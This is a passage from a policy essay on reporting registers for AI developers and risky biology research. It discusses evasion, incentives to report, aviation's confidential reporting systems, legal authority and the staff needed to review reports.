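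In AI, the documented cases also concern restrictions on access. Chinese companies have responded to US export controls by renting chips in Southeast Asia, and large numbers of controlled chips have reached China despite the rules. Sastry and colleagues expected such evasion, and also warned that the controls would strengthen China's incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. The Chinese companies wanted chips they could not lawfully buy. An American developer that can buy all the chips it wants has much less to gain from moving, and would be unlikely to relocate a data centre to avoid 333 hours of paperwork.

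A developer can avoid registration by keeping a product out of a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new models that handle images as well as text in the European Union, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The case shows that a large company will withhold a model from Europe over regulation, but not that registration drives developers away, because Meta's dispute was mainly about data protection. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that is never placed on the EU market may never appear on the Commission's list.

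### When honesty is expensive

Heavy penalties are meant to make people report, but they can fail if people also expect to lose time or funding by reporting. Suppose a biologist with four years left on a grant gets an unexpected result and isn't sure whether it counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. If she reports it, she expects to lose three months to the review and sees a 20 per cent chance of losing the rest of the grant. If she says nothing, she sees a 2 per cent chance that the agency will find out, in which case she would lose five years of funding.

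- Expected cost of reporting: 3 + (0.20 × 48) = 12.6 months
- Expected cost of silence: 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 months

Doubling the penalty to ten years would raise the second figure only to 2.4 months. With the existing penalty, the agency would have to raise the chance of detection to 21 per cent to make the two figures equal. If it instead answered within two weeks and ended only 5 per cent of the grants, she would lose about 2.9 months by reporting, and a detection rate of just under 5 per cent would be enough. Many scientists would report anyway out of conscience, but the rules should not rely on that.

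Few people have to lie outright to stay off a register. One workshop participant predicted that investigators would "become wordsmiths" and describe their projects in ways that avoid the rules. Wain-Hobson approves of placing the responsibility on the investigators. They know the experiments best, but that knowledge also makes it easier for them to find harmless-sounding words.

Aviation has long protected people who report safety problems. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting system, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the agency handed the job of collecting the reports to NASA, which cannot punish pilots and removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has since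 collected more than two million reports.

Denmark offers something closer to a before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, promised them confidentiality and protected them from punishment for what they reported. They could still be penalized for failing to report. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, an increase far too large to be explained by flying having become more dangerous.

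A biological or AI register could borrow this arrangement for honest mistakes. An investigator who promptly corrected an attestation, or a developer who found an error in its compute total, would face no penalty for the original mistake. The same protection would be harder to justify for someone who planned a prohibited experiment, because the plan is deliberate and not an accident like a pilot's slip. The number of reports also would not show officials how often a problem occurs. NASA warns of this limit in its own reports, which come only from people who chose to file them.

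Protection also doesn't stop people from filing reports merely to be safe. American banks, casinos, money transfer firms and other businesses sent the Treasury about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in its 2023 financial year. A bank can get into serious trouble for missing a criminal but rarely for reporting an innocent customer, so its staff report when in doubt. Nobody can investigate millions of reports, though police sometimes find one useful years later.

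Biology could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Participants in the study by Gillum and colleagues noted that the 2024 policy covered changes to the range of hosts a microbe can infect. One said people at the university made such changes "all the time" in low-risk organisms. Some wanted a list of agents for guidance, but saw that researchers would then treat anything not on it as safe. The participants' most practical request was for real cases, with an explanation of what had worried officials about each.

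### Who may ask, and who can read the answers

The Commerce proposal relied on the Defense Production Act. Critics argued that the president had stretched a law about military supply to require routine reporting on AI, which they saw as a civilian technology that Congress had chosen not to regulate. In March 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI".

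The Act's wording gives the government a good case. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and its definition of national defence includes homeland security, space and some energy production. It also doesn't limit a study to one round of questions.

The critics' best argument is that the AI rule looks more like safety supervision than a study of industrial capacity. Most surveys under the programme that Commerce planned to use cover topics such as employment, finances and supply chains. The AI rule would have required quarterly reports, with no end date, on whether models could help make biological weapons or copy themselves. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, which would have made the rule harder to defend. A single survey would probably have survived a challenge, but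 a permanent reporting system was less certain to. President Trump revoked the order before any court decided.

In biology, the government's authority comes mostly from its grants, and people often complain that it is too weak. Some of the biosafety staff at the workshop wanted a regulation with fines instead. A statute would establish the government's authority in both fields, but it would not provide staff to read the reports.

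AI registers require only a modest amount of reading. If ten large developers each send New York four summaries a year, officials there receive 40, which a small team could manage. It is harder to hire people who can recognise a misleading account of a frontier model, because the companies that write these accounts can pay them far more. In California, the summaries go to an office that usually handles wildfires and earthquakes. New York has set up a specialist office and charges developers for its costs, which is probably the better model. There appears to be no public figure for how many staff in either state can assess the reports.

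A biology register needs more staff to read its submissions. Suppose researchers submit 10,000 negative attestations a year and the review body audits the maximum 25 per cent, spending a day on each. The audits would take 2,500 working days, or about 11 full-time staff. These staff must understand the experiments, so many will come from the field whose work they are judging.

Checking facts on site takes still more people. In 2025 BIS, which runs US export controls, reportedly had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region with many of the data centres whose customers it now wants to know about. If an office cannot check the answers it receives, companies will learn that they gain nothing by answering carefully.

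### Mistaking the list for the world

An incomplete register can do harm when people forget it is incomplete. Workshop participants feared that the 2024 policy would be "performative" and compared it to airport security that reassures passengers without making them safer. Officials can be reassured in the same way. The Food and Drug Administration told GAO that it had never denied funding or approval to a pathogen project because of research risks. That could mean that every proposal was safe, that researchers fixed the problems beforehand, or that reviewers missed some problems. A minister who sees only that there were no denials may conclude that the reviewers have nothing to do and cut their budget.

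The mistake could also injure someone directly. A city might give its fire service a list of registered pathogen laboratories, and a crew might then answer a call at a warehouse that isn't on it. A crew that knows the list covers only select agents will still be careful around unlabelled freezers, but one that believes it covers every laboratory may go in without protective equipment. The building could hold a laboratory like the one in Reedley.
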